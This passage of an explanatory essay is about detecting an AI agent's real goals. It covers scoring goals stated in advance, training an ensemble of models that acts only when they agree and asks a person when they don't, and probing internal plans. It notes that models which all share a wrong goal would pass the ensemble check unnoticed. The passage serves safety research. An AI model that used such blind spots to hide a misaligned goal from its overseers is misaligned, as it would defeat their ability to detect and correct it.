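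Such a score makes sense only for goals that the observer states in advance, since some goal can always be made to fit afterwards. The list of candidate goals also limits what the observer can find. An agent that seeks red things in mazes might seek something else in an office building. If no test includes an office, the observer can't tell whether the agent seeks red things in both places or only in mazes.

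It may help to train many systems in the same way and see where they disagree. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* discusses a similar algorithm for safety, which might train a hundred models from different starting points, act only when they agree, and ask a person for guidance when they don't. If at least one model is harmless and always right, a harmful model can block an answer but can't determine one. The disagreements would also show a researcher which situations distinguish between the goals that training left open. But if all hundred models had learned to seek red things, they would agree about every maze, and the researcher would have no sign that anything was wrong.

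Even the right choices reveal only a behavioral objective. An agent that searches for routes to red objects can behave just like one that follows a fixed rule of turning toward anything red, but only the first has a mesa-objective. To distinguish them, researchers have to change something inside the system, as Taufeeque and colleagues did when they erased the Sokoban network's stored plans. This kind of test can show that a system relies on a plan. To find out what the plan is for, researchers also have to change the system's internal ranking of outcomes and see whether its choices change to match.
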